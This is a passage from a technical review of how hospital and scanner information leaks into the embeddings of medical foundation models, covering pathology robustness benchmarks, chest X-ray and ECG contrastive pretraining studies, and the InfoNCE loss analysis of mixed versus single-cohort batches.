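The most detailed tests come from pathology, where laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue. Software divides each scanned slide into small patches, and the encoder produces an embedding for each patch.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. Logistic regression identified the centre with 93–99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69–83%. For each patch, they also examined the 50 nearest embeddings. They divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre and called the ratio a robustness index. Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2.

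The centre also contributed to errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, the patches behind the error came from the same centre as the patch being classified more often than the 20% expected by chance. With the Phikon-v2 encoder, more than 95% of the closest such patches came from the same centre.

PathoROB, a larger public benchmark, uses a different index. Suppose a tumour patch has ten nearest neighbours: six tumour patches from its own centre, three from another centre, and one normal patch from its own centre. Nine share its tissue type and seven share its centre, so de Jong's index is 9/7, or 1.29. PathoROB's index excludes the six that match on both, because either similarity could explain why they are close. The result is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1.

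BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed PathoROB with partners, reports tests of 20 encoders on patches from 34 centres. Simple probes identified the centre with 88–98% accuracy. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the encoders' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and encoders trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

One weakness of the PathoROB index, according to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models*, is that it counts a patch only if at least one of its nearest neighbours matches it on tissue or centre but not both. On Camelyon, a dataset of lymph-node slides, only 10–46% of patches met this condition, and the patches that met it differed between encoders. The index also ignores how far away the neighbours are.

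The paper proposes a margin that scores each patch. Let S be the patch's average distance to the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from another centre, and O its average distance to the five nearest patches with a different tissue type from the same centre. The margin is (O − S)/(O + S). It is positive when tissue type affects distance more than the centre does, and negative when the centre has the larger effect. The table gives the results for five of the 20 encoders on Camelyon. The two accuracies come from classifying each patch by its nearest neighbours.

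| Encoder | Centre accuracy | Tissue accuracy | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 95.4% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 97.1% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |

All five encoders reveal both the centre and the tissue type almost perfectly, but they differ greatly in whether centre or tissue type determines the nearest neighbours. Small differences in centre accuracy near 100% were still informative, since ranking all 20 encoders by centre accuracy almost exactly reversed their ranking by median margin (a correlation of −0.94).

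### A chest X-ray test of pretraining and site leakage

Bouaziz and Chebouba measured both the hospital information in a model's embeddings and the model's diagnostic performance. They took ResNet-18, a small image network already trained on ordinary photographs, and pretrained it further with contrastive learning on unlabelled X-rays from the NIH and CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection. Each batch of 128 images was half NIH and half CheXpert, and each positive pair consisted of two altered copies of one image.

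They then froze the encoder, trained a linear pneumonia head on NIH labels and tested it on RSNA, a dataset from a pneumonia-detection competition. A second version added adversarial training, which penalises the encoder when a classifier can identify the hospital. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds.

| Encoder | AUROC on RSNA | Site-probe accuracy, NIH or CheXpert |
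|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs only | 0.674 ± 0.015 | Near 100% |
| With contrastive pretraining | 0.780 ± 0.020 | 98.9% |
| With contrastive and adversarial training | 0.724 ± 0.096 | 85.0% |

Contrastive pretraining raised AUROC by 0.107 even though the embeddings still revealed the hospital almost perfectly. Adversarial training removed some of that information, but the average AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.724. This drop is smaller than the spread between runs, so it does not show that adversarial training did harm. However, the team had chosen the strength of the adversarial penalty partly by its effect on AUROC in the target data, which should have favoured adversarial training.

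The study did not pretrain an encoder with single-cohort batches, so we cannot tell whether mixed batches helped or hurt the model. Bouaziz and Chebouba also treat RSNA as a held-out hospital, but the competition's organisers took its images from the NIH collection and had radiologists relabel them. The head was therefore trained and tested on images from the same source, where hospital information was unlikely to cause errors.

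The other tests are inconclusive. On CheXpert's validation images, adversarial training raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.800, but only eight of those patients had pneumonia. When the team held out each of the three datasets in turn, contrastive pretraining improved AUROC by about 0.095. This is better evidence that pretraining on several sources can help, since CheXpert does come from a different hospital.

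### When a prediction head uses hospital information

A probe can easily detect information that has no effect on a head's predictions. A linear head outputs w·e plus a constant, where e is the embedding and w is a list of weights. Suppose a new hospital's machine shifts every embedding by the same amount, δ. The head's output then changes by w·δ. If the weights on the numbers that changed are all zero, w·δ is zero and the predictions stay the same, even though a probe could identify the hospital perfectly.

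If w·δ is not zero, every patient's predicted log-odds shift by the same amount. With w·δ = 1.5, a predicted risk of 10% becomes 33%. AUROC stays the same, but the risk estimates are wrong. AUROC can fall if the shift varies from patient to patient, or if the head is not linear, as in Khattak's study. Hospital information can therefore affect even a head trained only on Boston labels, because its inputs change when recordings come from another hospital.

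Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned the same 384 breast-cancer slides on five machines, so the patients and staining could not explain any difference. The embeddings from most of the 14 encoders they tested varied clearly with the scanner. AUROC stayed largely the same, but the predicted probabilities shifted. Robustness did not simply increase with the amount of training data, which qualifies the correlation found with PathoROB.

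The head's training data can turn harmless hospital information into a shortcut. For the margin study, the researchers trained heads to classify tissue from frozen embeddings. They varied the association between centre and tissue type in the training data from none to complete, while keeping the number of patches from each centre and of each type fixed. They then tested the heads on balanced data from the same centres. Encoders with higher median margins lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were weaker at centres not used in training (0.64 to 0.85) because other differences between centres also affected performance.

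### What removing hospital information can cost

de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove hospital information from finished embeddings without affecting medical information, because the two probably overlap. Suppose the direction from the average healthy embedding to the average ill one is at 30° to the direction from one hospital's average to the other's. Deleting the hospital direction would also remove half the distance between the ill and healthy averages.

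Differences in disease rates create a further conflict. In the example of hospitals A and B, a probe could identify the hospital with 63.5% accuracy from pneumonia status alone. An encoder that held every probe to 50% would have to discard some information about pneumonia. This does not explain Bouaziz and Chebouba's result, because pneumonia rates in their training data were 0.9% at the NIH and 2.4% in CheXpert, so even perfect information about pneumonia would raise a probe's accuracy to only 51%. Their encoder could in principle have lost far more hospital information without losing any information about pneumonia.

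Two recent pathology studies reduced the influence of the hospital with little or no loss of performance on medical tasks. In one, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten encoders and raised the average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity also rose, from 0.398 to 0.411, as did the average score on a set of slide-level tasks, from 54.9% to 56.6%. The team's company had not published the training method by September 2026, so other researchers cannot yet reproduce the result.

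*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method, SPECTRA, and tests it on seven encoders. The PathoROB index rose for all of them, by 0.05 to 0.37. The researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which may inflate these gains, but gene-activity predictions also improved on average for every encoder. On one dataset, however, the share of nearest neighbours with the same cancer type fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.03. A higher index does not mean that the hospital information has disappeared, because the index measures only whether tissue type or hospital has more influence on the nearest neighbours.

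SPECTRA is trained to match a patch to the same piece of tissue scanned or stained differently. The correct match and all the negatives share one scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner does not help find the match. Single-cohort batches also take their negatives from one source, but SPECTRA's positive pairs span different scanners and stains, so it needs slides prepared and scanned in several ways.

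## How the contrastive loss rewards recognising the hospital

In the ECG study, both recordings in a positive pair come from the same cohort, while most negatives in a mixed batch come from other cohorts. An encoder that recognises the cohort can therefore rule out most negatives without learning anything about the patient. The loss formula shows how much this lowers the loss, and why it has no effect in a single-cohort batch.

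### The InfoNCE loss

InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It works like a multiple-choice question with one right answer. For a recording i whose partner is j, Khattak and colleagues write it as

ℓ(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

- zᵢ is the list of numbers for recording i, taken from the small extra network on top of the encoder.
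- sim(u, v) is the cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 if u and v point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- The sum runs over every other recording k in the batch, which means the partner and the 1,022 negatives.
- τ is the temperature, which Khattak's team set to 0.1.

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct partner. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when it is one half. Training lowers the average loss over all recordings in the batch.

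The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.9 to recording i and a negative has 0.5. With τ = 0.1, their terms in the sum are e⁹ and e⁵, so the partner's term is 55 times as large. With τ = 1, it would be only 1.5 times as large. At a low temperature, the loss depends mostly on the few negatives most similar to recording i.

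### What recognising the cohort is worth

Suppose there are 512 candidates for the partner, 128 from each of four cohorts. An encoder that recognises nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/512, and its loss is ln 512, or 6.24.

Now suppose the encoder recognises only the cohort. It gives all recordings from one cohort the same embedding, far from those of the other cohorts. This leaves 128 equally likely candidates, so the loss is ln 128, or 4.85. Recognising the cohort has saved ln 4, or 1.39. (With the ECG study's 1,023 candidates, the saving is the same to two decimal places.)

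In a single-cohort batch, the same encoder gives all 512 candidates the same embedding. Its loss is 6.24, so recognising the cohort saves nothing.

The table also includes an encoder that recognises something about the patient, such as a combination of age, sex and heart rhythm shared by one in 16 patients in every cohort.

| What the encoder recognises | Loss in a mixed batch | Loss in a single-cohort batch |
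|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Cohort only | 4.85 | 6.24 |
| Patient features only | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Both | 2.08 | 3.47 |

In a mixed batch, recognising the cohort lowers the loss as much as recognising two unrelated yes-or-no facts about the patient, each true of half the patients. Recognising one such fact, such as the patient's sex, lowers the loss by at most 0.69. Recognising the cohort stops helping only when the encoder can pick out the partner from the patient's features alone, because the loss then cannot fall any further.

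The low temperature makes the reduction in loss larger. If the four cohorts' embeddings are as far apart as possible, the similarity between cohorts is −1/3. With τ = 0.1, a candidate from the wrong cohort then counts about two millionths as much as one from the right cohort, and the loss falls by almost the full amount possible. With τ = 1, a candidate from the wrong cohort would count about a quarter as much, and the loss would fall by 0.80.

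When cohorts differ in size, the saving differs between patients. If a cohort supplies a share p of the patients, recognising it leaves about 512p candidates and saves ln(1/p). The average saving over all patients is

H(Z) = Σ p ln(1/p),

which is the entropy of the cohort Z. In the ECG study, each batch takes two recordings per patient, so the shares depend on the number of patients and not on the number of recordings.

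| Cohort | Patients | Share | Saving per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 127,041 | 10.4% | 2.27 |
| Nashville | 252,294 | 20.6% | 1.58 |
| Shanghai | 420,956 | 34.4% | 1.07 |
| CODE | 424,577 | 34.7% | 1.06 |

The average saving is 1.29, slightly below the 1.39 for four equal cohorts. Recognising the cohort reduces the loss most for patients from the smallest cohort. If one hospital supplied 95% of the patients and another 5%, the average saving would be 0.20, so the incentive is weak when one hospital dominates the pool.

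### How an easy feature displaces others

Recognising the hospital lowers the loss by 1.39 out of 6.24, so learning about patients as well can still lower it much further. However, experiments on images show that an easy feature can stop a network from learning harder ones.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, formed positive pairs from two altered copies of an image and attached the same random number to both. The number was easy to read and unrelated to the image. Just a few bits of it made the embeddings useless for recognising handwritten digits (recording which of four equally sized cohorts an image came from takes two bits). Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not prevent this. The added number hardly affected a model trained to reconstruct the images.

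In another experiment, each image contained two digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the team enlarged the other from 20 to 80 pixels. With τ = 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. A network trained with labels still recognised the small digit 99% of the time, so the images contained enough information to identify it. The contrastive network could find each image's partner from the large digit alone, and it learned little about the small one.

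These images were artificial, and the random number was designed to be as easy as possible to read. A hospital's signature in an ECG may be harder to learn, in which case it would compete less with the patient's features.

A lower loss does not guarantee a better encoder. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss were better at identifying colour, the easiest feature, but worse at identifying shape and texture. Similarly, an encoder pretrained on mixed batches could reach a low loss partly by recognising hospitals and be less useful for predicting disease.

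### The same result in terms of mutual information

In the ln 4 example, the cohort is separate from the patient's features. Mutual information, which measures how much one recording reveals about another, gives a more general statement. Let X and Y be a patient's two recordings. Let p(y) be how common recording y is overall, and p(y|x) how likely it is as the partner of recording x. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average of ln[p(y|x)/p(y)] over real pairs. It is 0 when X reveals nothing about Y, because the ratio is then always 1. If X reveals only which of four equal cohorts Y belongs to, the ratio is 4 for every real pair and I(X;Y) is ln 4.

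Van den Oord and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when each candidate's score is proportional to this ratio. They also show that

I(X;Y) ≥ ln N − loss,

where N is the number of candidates. For the encoder that recognises only the cohort, the right-hand side is ln 512 − ln 128, or ln 4.

Now suppose that either recording is enough to identify the cohort, z. Recording y can occur only in its own cohort, so p(y) = p(z) p(y|z), and the ratio splits into two factors:

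p(y|x) / p(y) = [1/p(z)] × [p(y|x) / p(y|z)]

The first factor is the credit for matching the cohort, and the second is the credit for matching the patient within that cohort. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

I(X;Y) = H(Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, or how much one recording reveals about the other when the cohort is known. In the table of losses, the encoder that recognises both the cohort and the patient's features lowers the loss in a mixed batch by ln 64, with ln 4 coming from the cohort and ln 16 from the patient's features.

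In a single-cohort batch, the negatives come from p(y|z) instead of p(y). The best score is then the second factor alone, and H(Z) drops out. If the cohort can't be identified perfectly from the recordings, the first term in a mixed batch is smaller than H(Z), so single-cohort batches remove less.

Mutual information explains where the reward comes from, but the loss measures it poorly. The loss gives a lower bound on mutual information that can never exceed ln N, where N is the number of candidates, and *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) points out that the bound is loose whenever the true value is higher. If an ECG identified exactly one of the study's 1.2 million patients, the mutual information would be 14.0 nats, but the bound with 512 candidates could be at most 6.24.

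Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, arguing that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimated mutual information more accurately, but the resulting embeddings were no better for later tasks. The saving of ln 4 follows directly from the loss, so it does not depend on this dispute.

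### Conditional InfoNCE

In *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) used conditional mutual information to remove an unwanted variable Z, such as the speaker's identity in a voice recording, from embeddings. In both of the losses they proposed, the positive and all the negatives have the same value of Z.

The first, conditional InfoNCE, uses a scoring function f(x, y, z) that receives the value of Z along with the two recordings. The second, weak-conditional InfoNCE, uses an ordinary scoring function f(x, y). Tsai and colleagues prove that neither can exceed the conditional mutual information. If each name stands for the highest value of ln N − loss that any scoring function can reach, then

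weak-conditional InfoNCE ≤ conditional InfoNCE ≤ I(X;Y|Z).

Each training step with the weak-conditional form fills a batch with one speaker's recordings, computes ordinary InfoNCE and updates the network, and the next step uses another speaker. Using cohorts instead of speakers gives the single-cohort batch. Khattak and colleagues also compute ordinary InfoNCE within one cohort at a time, and their network never receives a cohort label. The proof therefore covers their method, although they present it as new and do not cite the work on the weak-conditional form.

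The weak-conditional form also has its own upper limit, called weak-conditional mutual information. This is the average over real pairs of

ln [ p(x, y) / Σ_z p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z) ].

The denominator is how often x and y would occur together if recordings were paired at random within each cohort. The resulting limit is usually lower than I(X;Y|Z), but the two are equal if both recordings reveal the cohort, because only one value of z then contributes to the sum.

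An encoder that recognises the cohort can therefore do as well as one that receives the cohort label. Recognising the cohort can help even when every recording in the batch comes from the same one. The cohort then gives no clue to which recording is the partner, but it can still help the encoder judge how distinctive a patient's other features are. Signs of old age, for example, rule out more candidates in a young cohort than in an old one, so the best score for two recordings that share those signs depends on the cohort.

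### Hospital information without a reward

Unlike adversarial training, single-cohort batches do not penalise hospital information, so it may remain in the embeddings simply because nothing removes it.

A theorem by Robinson and colleagues suggests a more favourable outcome. They prove that when the positive and all the negatives in a batch share some feature, any encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses that feature, so that the distribution of embeddings is the same for every value of it. If the shared feature were the hospital, a site probe would do no better than chance, because negatives push each other apart and each cohort's embeddings therefore spread evenly over all possible directions.

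The theorem assumes unlimited negatives, an encoder that can represent any function, and mutually independent features. Real cohorts violate the independence assumption because patients' age and health differ between cohorts.

To see how strong the pressure is in a finite batch, suppose a share c of an embedding's squared length encodes the cohort and the rest encodes the patient. In a single-cohort batch, the similarity between two recordings is c + (1 − c)s, where s is the similarity of the patient parts. The first term is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out of the loss. The factor 1 − c shrinks the differences between patients, as a higher temperature would.

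If s is 1 for the partner and 0 for each of 511 negatives, and τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 when c is 0, 0.06 when c is 0.1 and 1.49 when c is 0.5. Using half of the embedding for the cohort therefore raises the loss substantially, but using a tenth raises it by only 0.04, and a site probe could easily detect that tenth. The loss is also computed on the output of the extra network, which can discard hospital information that the encoder's output still contains. In the speech experiments by Tsai and colleagues, single-speaker batches removed some information about the speaker but left a good deal of it.

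The contrastive loss also rewards recognising differences within a cohort. Khattak's team found that mixed-batch pretraining clearly separated the two types of device in CODE. Suppose half of the patients in a CODE batch have both of their ECGs from one type and half have both from the other. Recognising the device then lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, even though the batch contains only one cohort. If each patient had a 10% chance of a different device at the second visit, the reduction would be 0.37. If the device at the second visit were unrelated to the device at the first, it would be zero. The same reasoning applies to departments, software versions and anything else that a patient's two recordings tend to share.

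### Nothing in the loss aligns the cohorts

A prediction head trained in Boston works in Shanghai only if similar patients at the two hospitals have similar embeddings. With single-cohort batches, the loss never compares a Boston recording with one from Shanghai, so it does not depend on how the two sets of embeddings are placed relative to each other. Applying the same rotation R to every Shanghai embedding leaves the loss unchanged, because (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v for any two Shanghai embeddings u and v.

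Suppose that embeddings lie on a circle and record only the patient's age, and that the four age groups are equally common.

| Position on the circle | Age in Boston | Age in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 30 | 90 |
| 90° | 50 | 30 |
| 180° | 70 | 50 |
| 270° | 90 | 70 |

The Shanghai embeddings follow the same order as Boston's but are rotated by 90°. A head trained in Boston would predict an age of 50 for Shanghai's 30-year-olds and 30 for its 90-year-olds, with an MAE of 30 years. Neither test for hospital information would detect this failure. Both hospitals have the same share of patients at each position, so a site probe would perform at chance and the maximum mean discrepancy would be zero.

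This possibility is consistent with the theorem on suppressed features. In their proof, Robinson and colleagues choose an encoder separately for each value of the shared feature and then combine the results. These encoders need not put similar patients in the same place.

Cho, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss*, prove a related result for batches of two positive pairs. Training on every possible batch has the same best embeddings as comparing all pairs at once, provided the embeddings have enough dimensions. Leaving out any batch changes the best embeddings. Single-cohort batches leave out a great many, since about 71% of all possible patient pairs in the ECG study come from different cohorts.

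Mixed batches compare these patients only as negatives, so they do not align the cohorts either. In the age example, the loss in a mixed batch would be the same whether the Shanghai embeddings were rotated by 90° or matched Boston's exactly. It would be lower if they moved into the gaps between Boston's. Only positive pairs that span two cohorts would directly reward alignment, and the ECG study had none.

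Alignment must therefore come from the network, which uses the same parameters for every cohort. If ageing changes the ECG in the same way in Boston and Shanghai, the parameters that detect it in one place will also detect it in the other. To rotate the Shanghai embeddings relative to the Boston ones, the network would have to recognise Shanghai recordings and process them differently, and training on single-cohort batches does little to encourage this. Cho and colleagues do not account for shared parameters in their proof, because they treat each embedding as freely adjustable. Alignment through shared parameters is plausible but not guaranteed, and it is least reliable when the recordings differ greatly, as with 12-lead hospital ECGs and single-lead recordings from a handheld device.

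### Harder negatives

Single-cohort batches could also improve an encoder for a reason unrelated to hospital information. Recordings from one hospital tend to resemble each other, which makes the partner harder to find, and training on these harder negatives can lead to better embeddings.

Part of the difference is the number of useful negatives. In the mixed batch of 512 candidates, an encoder that recognises the cohort effectively chooses among only 128, because the other 384 contribute almost nothing to the sum. In a single-cohort batch it chooses among all 512. Having four times as many negatives would probably make little difference, though. When Chen and colleagues increased the batch size from 512 to 2,048 on a large set of photographs, accuracy rose by at most 0.8 percentage points.

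The difficulty of the negatives seems to matter more. In *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020) chose negatives whose embeddings were fairly close to that of the image being matched, instead of random ones. This raised the accuracy of three contrastive methods by 2 to 5 percentage points. To tell a cat from other cats, a network has to learn details such as fur patterns, which it can ignore when the negatives are cars and tables. The team left out the closest images, since a network trained only on those might learn fine details and miss broader categories. They also had to introduce the harder negatives gradually, because starting with them led to poor embeddings.

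Robinson and colleagues found that training with easy negatives produced embeddings that captured colour well but shape and texture badly. Using harder negatives or lowering the temperature reversed this pattern.

Removing an unwanted variable and choosing harder negatives are mathematically similar. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, describe both as drawing negatives from p(y|z). To remove a variable, z is an attribute such as gender. To choose harder negatives, z is the image's position among the embeddings. Drawing each batch from a single cohort is a deliberate way to remove the cohort variable, and it may also make the negatives harder as a side effect.

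Harder negatives should improve predictions everywhere, including at the hospital that supplied the labels, whereas removing hospital information should help mainly at other hospitals. In the ECG study, results in Boston hardly changed while those at some other cohorts improved greatly, which favours the hospital-information explanation. A direct test would compare single-cohort batches with mixed batches whose negatives were equally hard, but Khattak and colleagues did not run one.

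## The electrocardiogram experiment: mixed against single-cohort batches

Mixed batches reward an encoder for recognising the cohort, but we can't tell from the loss formula how much this harms predictions. Khattak and colleagues measured the harm on ECGs. They released a preprint in September 2025, with results for age and sex only, and published a longer version in *PLOS Digital Health* a year later. They compared different cohorts as pretraining data, and also compared mixed with single-cohort batches.

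### Pairing a patient's ECGs

Diamant and colleagues developed the pretraining method, which they called patient contrastive learning. They compared it with other methods of pretraining the same encoder on the same ECGs, including CLOCS, which pairs different segments or leads of one ECG. The table gives results for linear models trained on 640 labelled ECGs. The autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct a recording. r² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains, and F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct. A perfect score on either is 1.

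| Task | Autoencoder | CLOCS | Patient pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (r²) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Sex (F1) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Thickened heart muscle (F1) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Atrial fibrillation (F1) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

A patient's ECGs in the pretraining data were 262 days apart on average. In that time the patient's sex and genes stay the same, and age and slow diseases change little, so an encoder that matches the two recordings has to learn these stable features. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, can come and go between visits, but two segments of one recording usually share it. CLOCS still scored higher at detecting atrial fibrillation with 20,480 labels (0.80 against 0.70).

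A patient's two ECGs also tend to come from the same hospital, and often from the same machine. This similarity could not help the model separate cohorts in Diamant's study, because all the pretraining ECGs came from one hospital, so every batch was single-cohort. The team also trained and tested each linear model at the same hospital, so the study did not show whether a model trained on one hospital's labels works at another.

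Age and sex are easy tests of this method because patient pairs favour these features. The published version of the Khattak study adds two clinical outcomes, death within five years and an ejection fraction below 40% (the left ventricle pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat).

### Pretraining on one cohort or on four

Khattak and colleagues kept the patient pairs and also randomly cropped each ECG and set parts of it to zero. They filtered out frequencies below 0.5 Hz and above 100 Hz, resampled every recording to 400 readings per second, and converted it to millivolts. This removed the crudest differences between cohorts, such as units and sampling rates.

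They pretrained one encoder on each of the four cohorts and a fifth on the pooled cohorts, using mixed batches. They included only patients with at least two ECGs. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the patients, and in each epoch the program drew two ECGs per patient at random.

The team then trained heads to predict age and sex in five cohorts: Boston, CODE, Shanghai, UK Biobank and PTB-XL. They trained each head on 10,000 ECGs and tested it on 2,000 others, all from the same cohort. The results in the table are averages over the five cohorts and six runs. The death rates cover only patients with five years of follow-up.

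| Pretraining data | Level of care | ECGs (millions) | ECGs per patient | Died within five years | Age MAE (years) | Sex AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Secondary | 1.11 | 8.7 | 35% | 8.19 | 0.942 |
| Nashville | Secondary | 1.41 | 5.6 | 32% | 8.20 | 0.942 |
| Shanghai | Primary | 1.56 | 3.7 | Not available | 8.23 | 0.924 |
| CODE | Primary | 1.12 | 2.6 | 16% | 8.40 | 0.934 |
| All four, mixed batches | Both | 5.20 | 4.2 | – | 7.86 | 0.955 |

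The pooled encoder did best on both tasks, overall and in each test cohort separately, including UK Biobank and PTB-XL, which were not in its training data. For its age error, the article gives an average of 7.86 and a 95% interval of 7.70 to 7.82. The interval does not contain the average, so at least one of these numbers is a misprint, but all three are clearly below 8.19.

The pooled encoder's lead may come from the variety of its training data or from the amount. The pool had three to ten times as many patients as any single cohort, and an epoch took 50 minutes on the pool compared with 5 on the Boston cohort alone. Pretraining on a pool cut down to the size of one cohort would have separated the two explanations, but Khattak's team did not do this.

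Among the single cohorts, Boston and Nashville produced better encoders than Shanghai and CODE despite having fewer patients. Khattak and colleagues suggest that patients in secondary care (hospital and specialist treatment) are sicker, so their ECGs vary more and the encoder learns more from them. The results for sex fit this explanation, but those for age fit it less well, because Boston, Nashville and Shanghai did not differ significantly and only CODE was clearly worse. The study also has no death rates for Shanghai, so its patients are only assumed to be healthier.

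The two secondary-care cohorts also had the most ECGs per patient, which could account for part of the advantage that Khattak and colleagues attribute to illness. When they pretrained another Boston encoder on the same two ECGs from each patient in every epoch, instead of drawing new ones, it did worse on age, sex and mortality, and its loss stopped improving while the other encoder's kept falling. The Nashville result is slightly more impressive than the Boston one, because Nashville was not among the five test cohorts, while Boston, Shanghai and CODE were.

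### A smaller study that found little difference

Soltanieh, Hashemi and Etemad (2023) report in *In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Self-supervised ECG Representation Learning for Arrhythmia Detection* that the choice of pretraining cohort made almost no difference. They pretrained encoders on either PTB-XL, with 21,837 ECGs, or Chapman, a Chinese dataset of 10,646, using three methods. SimCLR is contrastive and treats two altered copies of a recording as a positive pair. BYOL uses positive pairs but no negatives, and SwAV sorts recordings into clusters.

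They then trained heads on the labels of each test dataset. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for frozen encoders, first for those pretrained on Chapman and then for those pretrained on PTB-XL.

| Labels and test data | SimCLR | BYOL | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 76.0 / 76.6 | 76.0 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 79.6 |
| Chapman | 49.8 / 48.6 | 48.3 / 47.5 | 50.4 / 49.9 |
| Ribeiro (Brazil) | 90.0 / 87.9 | 86.2 / 84.3 | 93.4 / 87.0 |

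On PTB-XL and Chapman, pretraining on the other dataset lowered performance by at most about one percentage point. The gaps are larger on the Brazilian dataset, but it has only 827 ECGs, with a tenth of them used for testing.

This does not contradict the main result from Khattak and colleagues. Soltanieh and colleagues pretrained each encoder on one dataset, so they never mixed cohorts in a batch, and they trained each head on the dataset they tested it on. Their design resembles the first part of the Khattak study, where the four single-cohort encoders also differed little (by 0.21 years for age and 0.018 for sex). Khattak and colleagues ran a larger study, which could detect such small differences, and they gave those differences more weight.

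Soltanieh and colleagues proposed combining datasets in pretraining as future work and expected this to improve performance on data from other sources. In the second part of the Khattak study, combining cohorts in mixed batches made performance on such data worse.

### Heads trained in Boston and tested elsewhere

In the second part, Khattak and colleagues pretrained two encoders on the pool, the first with mixed batches and the second with single-cohort batches. For the second, they divided each cohort into batches of 512 patients and presented the batches in random order, so one step might use a batch from Shanghai and the next a batch from Nashville.

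The team trained ten heads per encoder for each task on half of the 1.17 million labelled Boston ECGs, keeping 10% for validation and 40% for testing. They also tested every head on 10,000 random ECGs from each outside cohort that had the necessary labels.

| Task | Test cohort | Seen in pretraining? | Mixed batches | Single-cohort batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (MAE, years) | Boston | Yes | 7.88 | 7.83 |
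| | CODE | Yes | 24.23 | 7.96 |
| | Shanghai | Yes | 14.33 | 7.38 |
| | UK Biobank | No | 5.79 | 5.88 |
| | PTB-XL | No | 7.79 | 7.68 |
| Sex (AUROC) | Boston | Yes | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| | CODE | Yes | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| | Shanghai | Yes | 0.659 | 0.942 |
| | UK Biobank | No | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| | PTB-XL | No | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| Ejection fraction below 40% (AUROC) | Boston | Yes | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| | Shanghai | Yes | 0.581 | 0.965 |
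| | UK Biobank | No | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| Death within five years (AUROC) | Boston | Yes | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| | CODE | Yes | 0.650 | 0.819 |
| | UK Biobank | No | 0.662 | 0.676 |

With mixed batches, the Boston heads failed in Brazil and Shanghai on every task. If ages in CODE follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, predicting the average age for everyone would give an MAE of about 15 years. The mixed-batch model's MAE was much worse in Brazil, at 24 years, and hardly better in Shanghai, at 14 years. Its AUROC for a low ejection fraction in Shanghai was not far above chance. With single-cohort batches, the same kind of head worked about as well in Brazil and Shanghai as in Boston.

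On the Boston test data, the two encoders differed by 0.05 years for age and by at most 0.002 in AUROC, so a developer with only those data could not have chosen between them.

### Why the failure occurred in cohorts the encoder had seen

In the first part of the study, heads trained on local labels in the Brazilian and Shanghai cohorts did better with the pooled, mixed-batch encoder than with any other. Its embeddings must therefore have retained a good deal of information about those patients' age and sex, but in a form that a head trained in Boston could not use.

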